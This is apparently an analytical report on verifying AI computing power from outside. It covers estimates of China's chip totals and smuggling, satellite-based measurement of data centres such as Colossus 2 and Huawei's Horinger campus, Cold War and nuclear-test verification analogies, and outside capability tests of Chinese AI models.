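The growth of the official total is harder to explain than its size. The total implies that China had about 0.80 million H100e in June 2025, 1.61 million in December and 2.21 million in June 2026, so it would have added 810,000 in the second half of 2025. Supply in those six months was probably smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025. If it made half of them in the second half of the year, and all of those were 910Cs, its best chip at the time, they would add about 310,000 H100e. Half of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate for the year adds 240,000, and other Chinese makers might add 100,000. Legal imports from Nvidia had almost stopped. Even on these generous assumptions, supply comes to about 650,000 H100e, which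 is 160,000 less than the official total implies.

The most likely explanation is that the earlier official figure was too low. Subtracting 650,000 from the 1.82 million in the count leaves about 1.2 million H100e in China in June 2025, well above the official 0.80 million. Operators may have taken months to install chips or enter them in the national register, and then caught up. If so, the 177 percent growth that China Daily reported for the year to June 2026 overstates how fast China was obtaining chips, even if nobody falsified anything.

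### The limit on Huawei's output

Later totals will depend more on Huawei, and outsiders can estimate how much it is able to make. Each AI chip needs fast memory beside it, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of layers of memory stacked on top of one another. Chinese factories make very little of it. Epoch AI therefore counted the memory available to Huawei in 2026 and worked out how many chips it could complete:

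| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million chips agrees with the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. It comes to about 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Half of Huawei's total would cover 440,000 of the 600,000 H100e that China officially added in the first half of 2026, and other makers, smugglers and chips in storage could plausibly supply the rest.

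China's target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030 is more demanding. Reaching it from 2,185 EFLOPS would require adding about 7.7 million H100e in four and a half years, or 1.7 million a year, nearly twice Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. Chinese memory production is growing, and the United States has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, so the target isn't impossible. But if the official total kept growing that fast without new imports or a large increase in memory production, there would be good reason to doubt that total.

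### An honest total can reveal smuggling

A government that reports its computing power truthfully may give away chips it would rather hide. If the official total covers only chips inside China, then

smuggled chips in the total = official total − legal imports − domestic chips

With the figures for the end of 2025, this is 1.61 million − 0.46 million − 0.90 million, or about 240,000 H100e. Errors in the two subtracted figures give a range of roughly 20,000 to 590,000, so the result is barely distinguishable from zero. It is also lower than both estimates of smuggling, as would happen if some owners of smuggled chips left them off the register.

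The remainder could have an innocent explanation. ChinaTalk left out a few small Chinese chipmakers, and operators might register graphics cards that it did not count. Even a reliable result would not show that officials knew where the chips came from, because operators may be able to register a centre's speed without submitting invoices for its chips.

A government could try to explain away the 240,000 by crediting them to Huawei. It would then have to claim about 310,000 extra 910Cs, a quarter more than all the Ascends in the count, and anyone who had counted the memory could ask where Huawei got enough for them. Better estimates of legal and domestic chips would therefore make it harder for a government to boast about its computing power while hiding smuggling.

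### Idle chips and "fake" clusters

A correct total of installed chips doesn't show how much the chips are used. The official utilisation rate for June 2026 was 71.4 percent. The Chinese technology site TMTPost estimated that in the first half of 2024 customers used 560 million of the 1.7 billion chip-hours that AI computing centres offered, which ChinaTalk gives as 32 percent. Of the 2.21 million H100e in June 2026, 1.58 million would be in use at the higher rate and about 710,000 at the lower one.

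The two rates are compatible because they are two years apart and demand grew quickly in between. In 2024 many Chinese companies had stopped training their own models, while ordinary use was only starting to grow quickly. The search company Baidu's models handled 250 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and 1 trillion a day in August. The lower rate also covers only part of China's chips, since 1.7 billion chip-hours over six months is about 390,000 chips running day and night.

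The official rate covers all computing facilities, most of which have little to do with AI. China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, according to Global Times. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they could supply 34 gigawatts. The AI chips in the official total would need about 2.3 gigawatts, or 7 percent of that, if they were as efficient as H100s. If utilisation were 32 percent for that 7 percent and 74.4 percent for everything else, the national average would still be 71.4 percent. The official rate could therefore be accurate even if most of the AI chips were idle.

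The rate may also measure how full the racks are. TMTPost's sources considered 40 to 60 percent reasonable for a public cloud, and thought that companies with private AI chips used them no more than 5 percent of the time. A national rate of 71.4 percent would therefore be surprising as a measure of chip use, but not as a measure of how much rack space is filled.

Chips can be busy and still be in the wrong place for training a large model. An Lin, a director at Alibaba Cloud, sorted China's "10,000-chip clusters" into three kinds:

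- In a **fake** cluster, a company owns 10,000 chips but has scattered them among several data centres, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each.
- In a **pseudo** cluster, the chips are in one building, but the owner divides them among separate jobs and cannot use them all for one model.
- In a **true** cluster, fast links and good software let all 10,000 train a single model together.

A chip adds the same amount to the national total whether it is in a true, pseudo or fake cluster. Many buyers lacked the skill to connect their chips. China's official count of facilities with more than 10,000 chips excludes fake clusters if the chips in each facility really share a site, but it doesn't separate pseudo clusters from true ones.

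Two countries with the same total computing power can differ in their ability to train leading AI models. ChinaTalk describes two hypothetical countries, each with 2 million H100e. One has 1.55 million chips, with its best 300,000 close together in a few data centres. The other has about 7 million chips, mostly older and slower. ChinaTalk expects only the first to be able to train the next generation of leading models. Sales records can partly distinguish these cases because they give the type of chip, but they don't show how the owner has connected the chips.

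### Tracing chips to their owners

The same method usually works better for American companies, because most of the big buyers have to publish accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the world's AI chips among their owners. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch AI compares these shares with what the customers report spending on equipment, and adjusts the shares where the two don't match.

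CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has reported several figures that can be checked against one another. It reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. It therefore added 1,472 watts for each new chip, close to the 1,454 that Epoch AI expected from the servers' specifications. Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's chips also implied revenue of $4.93 billion in 2025, and the company reported $5.1 billion. A company that invented its chip count would also have to invent matching power and revenue figures, and lying to investors about revenue is a crime.

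Sales records can also correct inflated figures for American projects. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI calculates that the chips should cost about half that, at under $50,000 each, and suggests that the $40 billion might include buildings or a later expansion. Oracle's total capital spending over the four quarters to November 2025 was about $35 billion.

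Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. But roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power has no named owner, and much of it probably belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies. That quarter amounts to several million H100e, more than China's whole official total. Smuggled chips are most likely to come from it, since the known cases mostly involve server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia.

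| Criterion | Counting chips from sales and trade records |
|---|---|
| Independence from the reporter | High for foreign sellers' accounts; low for domestic chipmakers; mixed for smuggling, which depends on prosecutors and journalists |
| Cost of faking | High for a listed company, which would have to falsify its accounts; low for a buyer who hides behind intermediaries |
| Size of error | For chips inside China, about a quarter too high or half too low; about a quarter of Nvidia's computing power has no named owner |
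| Direction detected | Both, if large: a doubled total, or hundreds of thousands of missing chips |
| Cooperation needed | None from the reporting government, but sellers have to publish their sales |

Knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to determine who uses it or where it is. OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they train on, and the 71 percent includes data centres that American companies have built abroad. A chip that Oracle owns in Malaysia and ByteDance rents could count towards the computing power of the United States, Malaysia or China. Before comparing national totals, an analyst would have to choose whether to count chips by owner, location or user, and do the same for every country.

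## Finding and measuring data centres from outside

Large AI data centres are easier to locate than a particular shipment of chips. The electricity they use becomes heat, and the cooling equipment covers the roof or stands in long rows outside. Anyone can buy a satellite photograph, count the cooling units and estimate how much computing the building can support.

### From a photograph to a number of chips

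Analysts usually start with leads about where a data centre might be, rather than by searching images of the ground. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group built its public database of AI data centres, describes leads from company announcements, local news, permits and social media. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. It recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

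Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation (in China, often inside its own building). A similar building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, which is enough to date when land was cleared and building began. To count fans, analysts need pixels of 30 centimetres or less, and a recent image that sharp can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars.

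The calculation has two steps:

IT power = number of cooling units × heat each can remove ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1, because lights and power supplies also heat the building. Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by everything else in the servers and network. Epoch AI uses a cooling unit's type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans to estimate how much heat it can remove, based on a relation fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

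Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good site to work through. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, began the project in March 2025. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers there on 22 August, with a total capacity of roughly 200 megawatts (MW), or 1.68 MW each. The rest follows from Epoch AI's method and an assumed cooling overhead of 1.2:

1. The IT power is 200 ÷ 1.2, or 167 MW.
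2. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 servers draws up to 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to allow for other equipment, which gives 2.09 kilowatts.
3. The site can therefore run 167 MW ÷ 2.09 kilowatts, or about 80,000 chips.
4. Each chip is worth 2.5 H100e, so the total is about 200,000 H100e.

SemiAnalysis estimated that there were roughly 110,000 chips, which works out at 1.8 kilowatts of cooling per chip and leaves almost nothing for overheads. Two analysts who agree on the cooling equipment can thus differ by more than a third in their chip counts. Chip names can also cause confusion. One GB200 unit contains two B200 chips, so a report of "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000.

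Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of 119 to 234 MW, or 143,000 to 280,000 H100e. This assumes that the analyst knows which chips are inside. The same 167 MW could support very different amounts of computing:

| Chip | Power per chip, with overheads | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
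| Nvidia GB200 | 2.09 kW | 2.5 | 200,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 1 | 115,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 kW | 0.76 | 85,000 |

A photograph of a data centre's roof can't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI usually infers them from its estimates of what each company owned about three months before the building opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that power at a Google site in Nebraska will grow by two-thirds by 2028, while computing capacity grows four and a half times as Google adds newer chips. Assuming the wrong chip generation could therefore cause a larger error in estimated computing capacity than miscounting half the cooling fans.

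The result also measures how many chips the site could cool at full power, which may be more than the number installed. An owner may build cooling for 80,000 chips before installing them.

### Permits, turbines and moving fans

Other evidence can narrow the range. American data centres need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permit documents often give the generators' number and size, and sometimes include blueprints and the owner's name. The generators can often run the whole site, but increasingly not at the biggest AI centres. Permits also describe plans, which change, and many countries don't publish these permits.

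Substations and on-site power plants provide a check that doesn't depend on cooling. At Colossus 1, xAI's older Memphis site, the local utility labelled one substation as 8 MW and another as 150 MW. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, a third was about the same size as the second, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility's announcement gave the same figure.

The study also compares Epoch AI's cooling estimate for Colossus 1, between 200 and 500 MW, with a published capacity of 300 MW. This is a weak test because the range is so wide and because 300 MW is only what the grid supplies. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, also counted 12 gas turbines of about 16.5 MW each, which brings the total to almost 500 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now puts the IT power at 340 MW. Adding the 40 percent that Epoch AI normally allows for cooling and other losses at such sites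 gives 476 MW for the whole facility, close to the combined supply from the grid and turbines.

**Signs of activity** help show whether a finished building is running. Satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan blade leaves coloured "ghosts" in the image. Water vapour above a cooling tower is another sign, and cars outside are a weaker one. None of these signs shows how many chips are switched on. Epoch AI's overview of its database puts average power use at 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

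Thermal cameras detect the heat a data centre gives off. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a campus in Vineland, New Jersey, in March 2026. One 50 MW building had a reported opening date of October 2025 and all its rooftop cooling in place, but the thermal review found that it was not operating. An analyst with only an ordinary photograph of the roof could have counted the building as operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a reason to choose examples where the method works well. Thermal satellites are also improving. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can resolve details 3.5 metres across.

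### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI launched its database of data centres in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By December 2026 the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and their share had risen to an estimated 46 percent. The 90 percent range is wide, at 30 to 79 percent, because Epoch AI has to estimate both the computing power at each site and the world total. Most of the sites are in the United States, and with some exceptions the database leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. The rest of the world's AI computing power is therefore mostly at sites that Epoch AI has not catalogued, and these are not necessarily hidden.

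The best test of the cooling model is to compare its results with independent figures. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and the model calculated from these that the towers provide 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every 3 gallons a minute, so the permit implies 212 MW.

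Epoch AI has only two comparisons of this quality, and the model was almost perfectly accurate in both. In comparisons with other references, such as a known number of chips, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. These good results are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double the prediction, depending on how the owner runs it. The factor of 1.4 is a sensible compromise between the specifications and the good results so far.

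Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Some buildings can't be measured this way. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

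Comparing independent sources reduces the risk of error. Epoch AI collected six estimates of the total power of each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some based on company statements and others on cooling or chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At Colossus 2 in June 2026, the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* compares these figures with a SpaceX filing to investors, which implied at least 830 MW.

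### Announcements that ran ahead of construction

Images are especially good at testing opening dates, because an analyst doesn't need to know anything about chips to see that a building has no roof. The Federation of American Scientists' study followed a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. It compared Khazna's announcements with photographs:

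| Khazna's announcement | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| October 2024: work has begun | True: the outline of the site and disturbed ground were visible the day before |
| April 2025: the "steel structures" are complete | Foundations were unfinished in early April, and the steel was at best nearing completion in August |
| October 2024: operational by the third quarter of 2025 | Workers were still making progress on the roof in November 2025 |
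| April 2025: first phase due in December 2026 | A realistic date, given the progress |

These checks can also confirm what a company says, as they did for the first announcement. The claim about steel looks false, but Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", as the study acknowledges. The original opening date was a forecast, so missing it doesn't prove that anyone lied. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to complete, and Khazna had promised this one in 15.

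According to the study, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but photographs from a flight that campaigners paid for in spring 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12, within the 15 that the authorities had approved by then.

Colossus 2 is the clearest case of an exaggerated capacity. In January 2026 Musk presented it as the first AI data centre to use a gigawatt, with 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI could find only 350 MW of cooling. With the same overheads as before, a gigawatt site would need roughly 860 MW. Even if the cooling model were wrong by a factor of two, the site would still have been short of cooling. By the calculation above, 350 MW would cool about 140,000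 Blackwell chips at full power, a quarter of the number Musk claimed.

Epoch AI's own forecast had also been too optimistic. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt in February 2026, but by January it had moved the date to May. It can count the cooling that already exists, but it has to guess from permits and past projects when a company will install more.

Trackers can also disagree about a whole industry. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that, according to an analysis based on SynMax's data, about 40 percent of American projects due in 2026 were at risk of missing their deadlines, some by more than three months. The companies denied this. SemiAnalysis dismissed similar claims that half of the year's data centres were late, and its own forecast for data centres that the largest cloud companies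 build themselves had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. Both findings can be right, because a forecast that already allowed for delays would not have to change when they happened.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, outside Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the campus has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

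The campus has three zones with almost identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, or none, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, and Cottier and Bye left them out. That left four buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Moving fans and water vapour suggested that three of them were running by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the growth of the site as they opened:

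| Date | Buildings running | IT power in use | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |

To estimate the number of chips from Horinger's power, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips took four months to go from sale to service. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e. That is 7.3 percent of the roughly 1.11 million H100e at Colossus 2. The 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which would be 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2's total even if that total were exact. Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2 throughout this range.

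Horinger uses 18 percent as much power as Colossus 2, which explains only part of the gap in computing capacity between them. The rest comes from Horinger's chips, which provide about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2.

Epoch AI took two inputs from sources other than overhead images. It reduced each building's capacity to about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger district. If Huawei's racks were full, the estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e. Epoch AI took the chip types from the same sort of sales estimates that analysts use to count China's chips. The Horinger estimate therefore can't independently confirm those sales figures, although finding too few buildings with enough cooling across China would cast doubt on them.

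### What one site can show about Hohhot's total

Hohhot's total of more than 125 EFLOPS covers the entire city. Lian doesn't give its precision. If it is FP16, as in the national series, the 96 percent meant for AI comes to

0.96 × 125 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) = about 121,000 H100e

When Lian reported the city's total in June 2026, Huawei's campus had about 41,000 H100e, a third of that total. The rest could easily be elsewhere, since Lian mentions large clusters belonging to several other operators in the city. China Daily reported that another centre, in Horinger, held 20 EFLOPS in 672 racks. If that is also an FP16 figure, the two sites together would have about 61,000 H100e, half of the reported total.

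The campus therefore sets only a minimum for Hohhot's total computing power. If the city had claimed 10 EFLOPS, the campus would have been good evidence that the figure was too low. To show that 125 EFLOPS is too high, an analyst would have to find every large data centre in the city and add up their computing power.

If the lower bound of 41,000 H100e is right, Hohhot could have overstated its AI capacity by a factor of three at most. With the same proportional error as the August estimate, the limit rises to nearly seven. Adding a second site gives a tighter limit for the region. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts Inner Mongolia's capacity at 363 EFLOPS in August 2026, or about 367,000 H100e at FP16. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a campus in the nearby city of Ulanqab had 123,000 H100e by October. Together with Huawei's 81,000, that makes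 204,000, more than half of the regional figure, so on these central estimates Inner Mongolia could not have overstated its total by a factor of two.

The timing of Hohhot's figures is odder than their size. The city had just over 122 EFLOPS in January 2026, according to China Daily (2026), and just over 125 in June. Huawei's second building came into use between March and May and added 22,000 H100e, or about 22 EFLOPS, by Epoch AI's estimate, yet the city's total rose by only about 3. Officials may have counted the building before it opened or been slow to update the total. Either would be a reporting fault, but neither would make 125 EFLOPS an exaggeration.

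Hohhot's target would be easier to test than its current total. The city aims to have more than 400 EFLOPS by the end of 2026, which means adding about 278,000 H100e in roughly half a year. With chips like those at Horinger, that would take about 580 MW of new IT power, or eleven more buildings like Huawei's there. Epoch AI finds that such buildings take about two years from the first work on the shell to full operation, so most of the eleven should have been visible by early 2025. Better chips or empty racks in existing buildings would reduce the number of new buildings needed. But if a search of the city found only two or three under construction, the target would look out of reach months before the deadline.

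*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres of all kinds, building by building, and put their capacity at over 24 gigawatts. Earlier published estimates had differed by a factor of 15. Even with a perfect map of this kind, an analyst would still have to work out which buildings held AI chips and which chips they were.

### Sites too small to recognise

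In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested how well a program could recognise data centres of different sizes in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the test and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). This is one small study, so the 10 MW limit is approximate, and a more determined search might find smaller sites.

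Koopmanschap and Barten explain the limit by the cooling equipment that each size of site needs:

| Size | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

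A site with 10,000 H100e can fit into about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling looks out of proportion to a building that size. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so an array of towers beside such a small building is suspicious. At a site with 1,000 H100e, the chillers look no more unusual than a supermarket's. A site with 100 H100e fits into a 12-metre container.

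Electricity records also don't reliably show whether a site is a data centre. A steady load of 10 MW stands out to a utility, but it could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A load of 0.1 MW is typical of medium-sized businesses, of which there are millions.

Recognising a data centre in a test is also easier than finding one in a whole country. Suppose a country has 100 data centres above 10 MW among 200,000 other large buildings. A program that recognised all 100 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would list 2,100 buildings, about 95 percent of them false alarms. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, it is doubtful that analysts can reliably find even very large sites without a lead. For this reason, Baker and colleagues consider satellite and infrared images most useful when combined with inspections of suspect buildings.

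All of these limits are for sites whose owners aren't trying to hide them. Concealment widens the uncertainty, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Sales records help because a secret site can't hold more chips than are unaccounted for.

| Criterion | Estimating compute from satellite images |
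|---|---|
| Independence from the reporter | High for buildings and cooling; lower for chip types and rack use, which often depend on company or local figures |
| Cost of faking | High for inventing a site; lower for hiding small ones |
| Size of error | Usually within a factor of 1.4 for power; about a factor of two for computing power at Horinger |
| Direction detected | Invented sites, false opening dates and large undeclared sites; few sites below 10 MW |
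| Cooperation needed | None for images; published permits help |

A government could fake a data centre by building the shell, fitting it with cooling equipment and leaving it empty. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. A convincing 100 MW fake might cost up to $1.2 billion, about a third of the price of a real one. To pass a thermal check, it would also have to give off as much heat as a working data centre.

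It is harder to find out who uses a data centre than to find out whether it exists. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX. The building, turbines and chips stayed the same, so nobody could have learned from photographs that a different company would be using them.

The limit of 10 MW also becomes less useful every year because newer chips do more work per watt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an improvement rate of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold about 100,000 in five years without any extra cooling on its roof. The paper therefore argues that inspectors should follow the chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding the buildings.

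## Testing claims about what a technology can do

Governments and companies also make claims about what their AI models can do, because a large data centre doesn't guarantee a good model. Outsiders have tested claims about other technologies. During the Cold War, American analysts had to judge how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and seismologists have since judged whether new nuclear powers' bombs were as large as those countries claimed.

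### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental missile. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then boasted of mass production. In November 1959 he told journalists that one factory had made 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

American intelligence could not check this well. U-2 spy planes had photographed strips of Soviet territory since 1956, but they left much of the country uncovered, and the overflights ended when a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 in May 1960. In August 1958 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 of these missiles ready in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 at the latest. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give higher figures than the Army and Navy.

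These were estimates of what Soviet industry could build, and Soviet leaders chose to build far less. The R-7 was enormous and took many hours to prepare for launch, so they waited for a better missile.

In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Analysts knew what to look for, because the R-7 missile needed a large launch pad and a railway to bring it there. As late as June 1961 the main American estimate was 50 to 100 launchers. By September, with more satellite photographs and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25. The Soviet Union had only a handful, four of them at Plesetsk in the north.

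The photographs could refute Khrushchev because they covered most of the places where an R-7 could be deployed. The U-2 flights had also found few launchers, but that proved little because they had left so much of the country unseen.

### Measuring a bomb from its tremor

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth, and stations in other countries record them. Seismologists average the stations' readings into a body-wave magnitude, m, and convert it to the explosive yield, Y, in kilotons of TNT:

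m = a + b × log₁₀(Y), so Y = 10^((m − a) ÷ b)

Seismologists can estimate the yield of an underground nuclear test from its seismic magnitude using the formula m = a + b log₁₀ Y, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A common value for b is 0.75, while a depends on the geology. It is about 4.45 in old, stable rock, such as that under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and about 4.05 in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs more of the seismic waves. An explosion of magnitude 5.2 would therefore have a yield of about 10 kilotons at the Kazakhstan site and 34 kilotons in Nevada.

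This difference once led to a false alarm. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet tests to 150 kilotons. A test of that size in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1, which the Nevada formula would convert to more than 500 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, partly because it corrected too little for the geology. In 1988 each side let the other measure an explosion at its own test site, which gave both a better formula.

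India said its three simultaneous nuclear explosions on 11 May 1998 had a total yield of about 55 kilotons, including 43 from a hydrogen bomb. The US Geological Survey measured a seismic magnitude of 5.2. *Monitoring Nuclear Tests* (Barker et al., 1998) estimated the total yield at 9 to 16 kilotons.

Indian scientists replied that the explosions were about a kilometre apart, so their waves had partly cancelled out in some directions. Using other stations, they calculated a magnitude of about 5.4. They also said that radioactive samples from the site indicated a yield of 50 kilotons, plus or minus 10, for the hydrogen bomb. The higher magnitude alone does not support the claim, since in stable rock it means about 18 kilotons. It would mean 63 kilotons with Nevada's value of a, but north-western India is usually considered stable. The radioactive samples would be better evidence if outsiders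 could test them. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had helped run the tests, said that the hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its design. The former head of India's atomic energy programme denied this.

**North Korea** said in January 2016 it had tested a hydrogen bomb. The international network that monitors nuclear tests measured a magnitude of 4.85, and the US Geological Survey measured 5.1. Under the formula for stable rock, these magnitudes correspond to explosions of 3.4 and 7.4 kilotons. A 100-kiloton bomb would have produced a magnitude of about 5.95. The White House said its first analysis was not consistent with a successful hydrogen bomb test.

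But North Korea's announcement had described a "smaller H-bomb", and a tremor shows how much energy a bomb released, not how it worked. The readings ruled out a large explosion and made the claim doubtful, but they did not rule out a small or failed device that used some hydrogen fuel. They also did not show what North Korea would be able to do next. In September 2017 it tested a bomb that caused a tremor of about magnitude 6.1. This corresponds to an explosion of roughly 160 kilotons, which is in the range of a hydrogen bomb.

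### How outsiders test an AI model

An outside test of an AI model is a capability evaluation, in which the tester gives the model a set of tasks under fixed conditions and counts how many it solves. A standard set of tasks is called a benchmark. How much the tester can learn depends on access:

| Access | What the tester can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read the developer's results and watch demonstrations | The developer chooses everything |
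| Through an interface | Send the model new tasks and score its answers | The developer can swap models, add filters or record the secret questions |
| Downloadable weights | Run the model privately, repeat tests, retrain it and examine its parts | The developer may have a better model that it has not released |

An "open-weight" model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with enough chips can run it. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest American ones are closed and available only through an interface. Published weights make some claims very easy to check. The *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone who downloads the weights can count them. Its claim of "frontier performance" is much harder to check.

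The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which its parent agency, NIST, now lists as CAISSI, has tested Chinese models since 2025. It prefers to download a model's weights. To test GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, it ran the model on cloud servers it controlled and did not use Z.ai's interface, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that a mistake in its own set-up would not make the model look worse than it was.

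Testing closed models requires more trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes running the test inside a secure area of the chip, which would let each side approve the program without seeing the other's secrets. The tester would then check that the weights matched those the developer used for its customers. Existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined government.

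### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published its first test of DeepSeek's models, comparing three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark, and in software engineering and cybersecurity it solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

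The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is more useful for checking boasts, because CAISI (2026) set its results beside the company's own. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. By CAISI's, it was close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. These are some of the scores behind that finding, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
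|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
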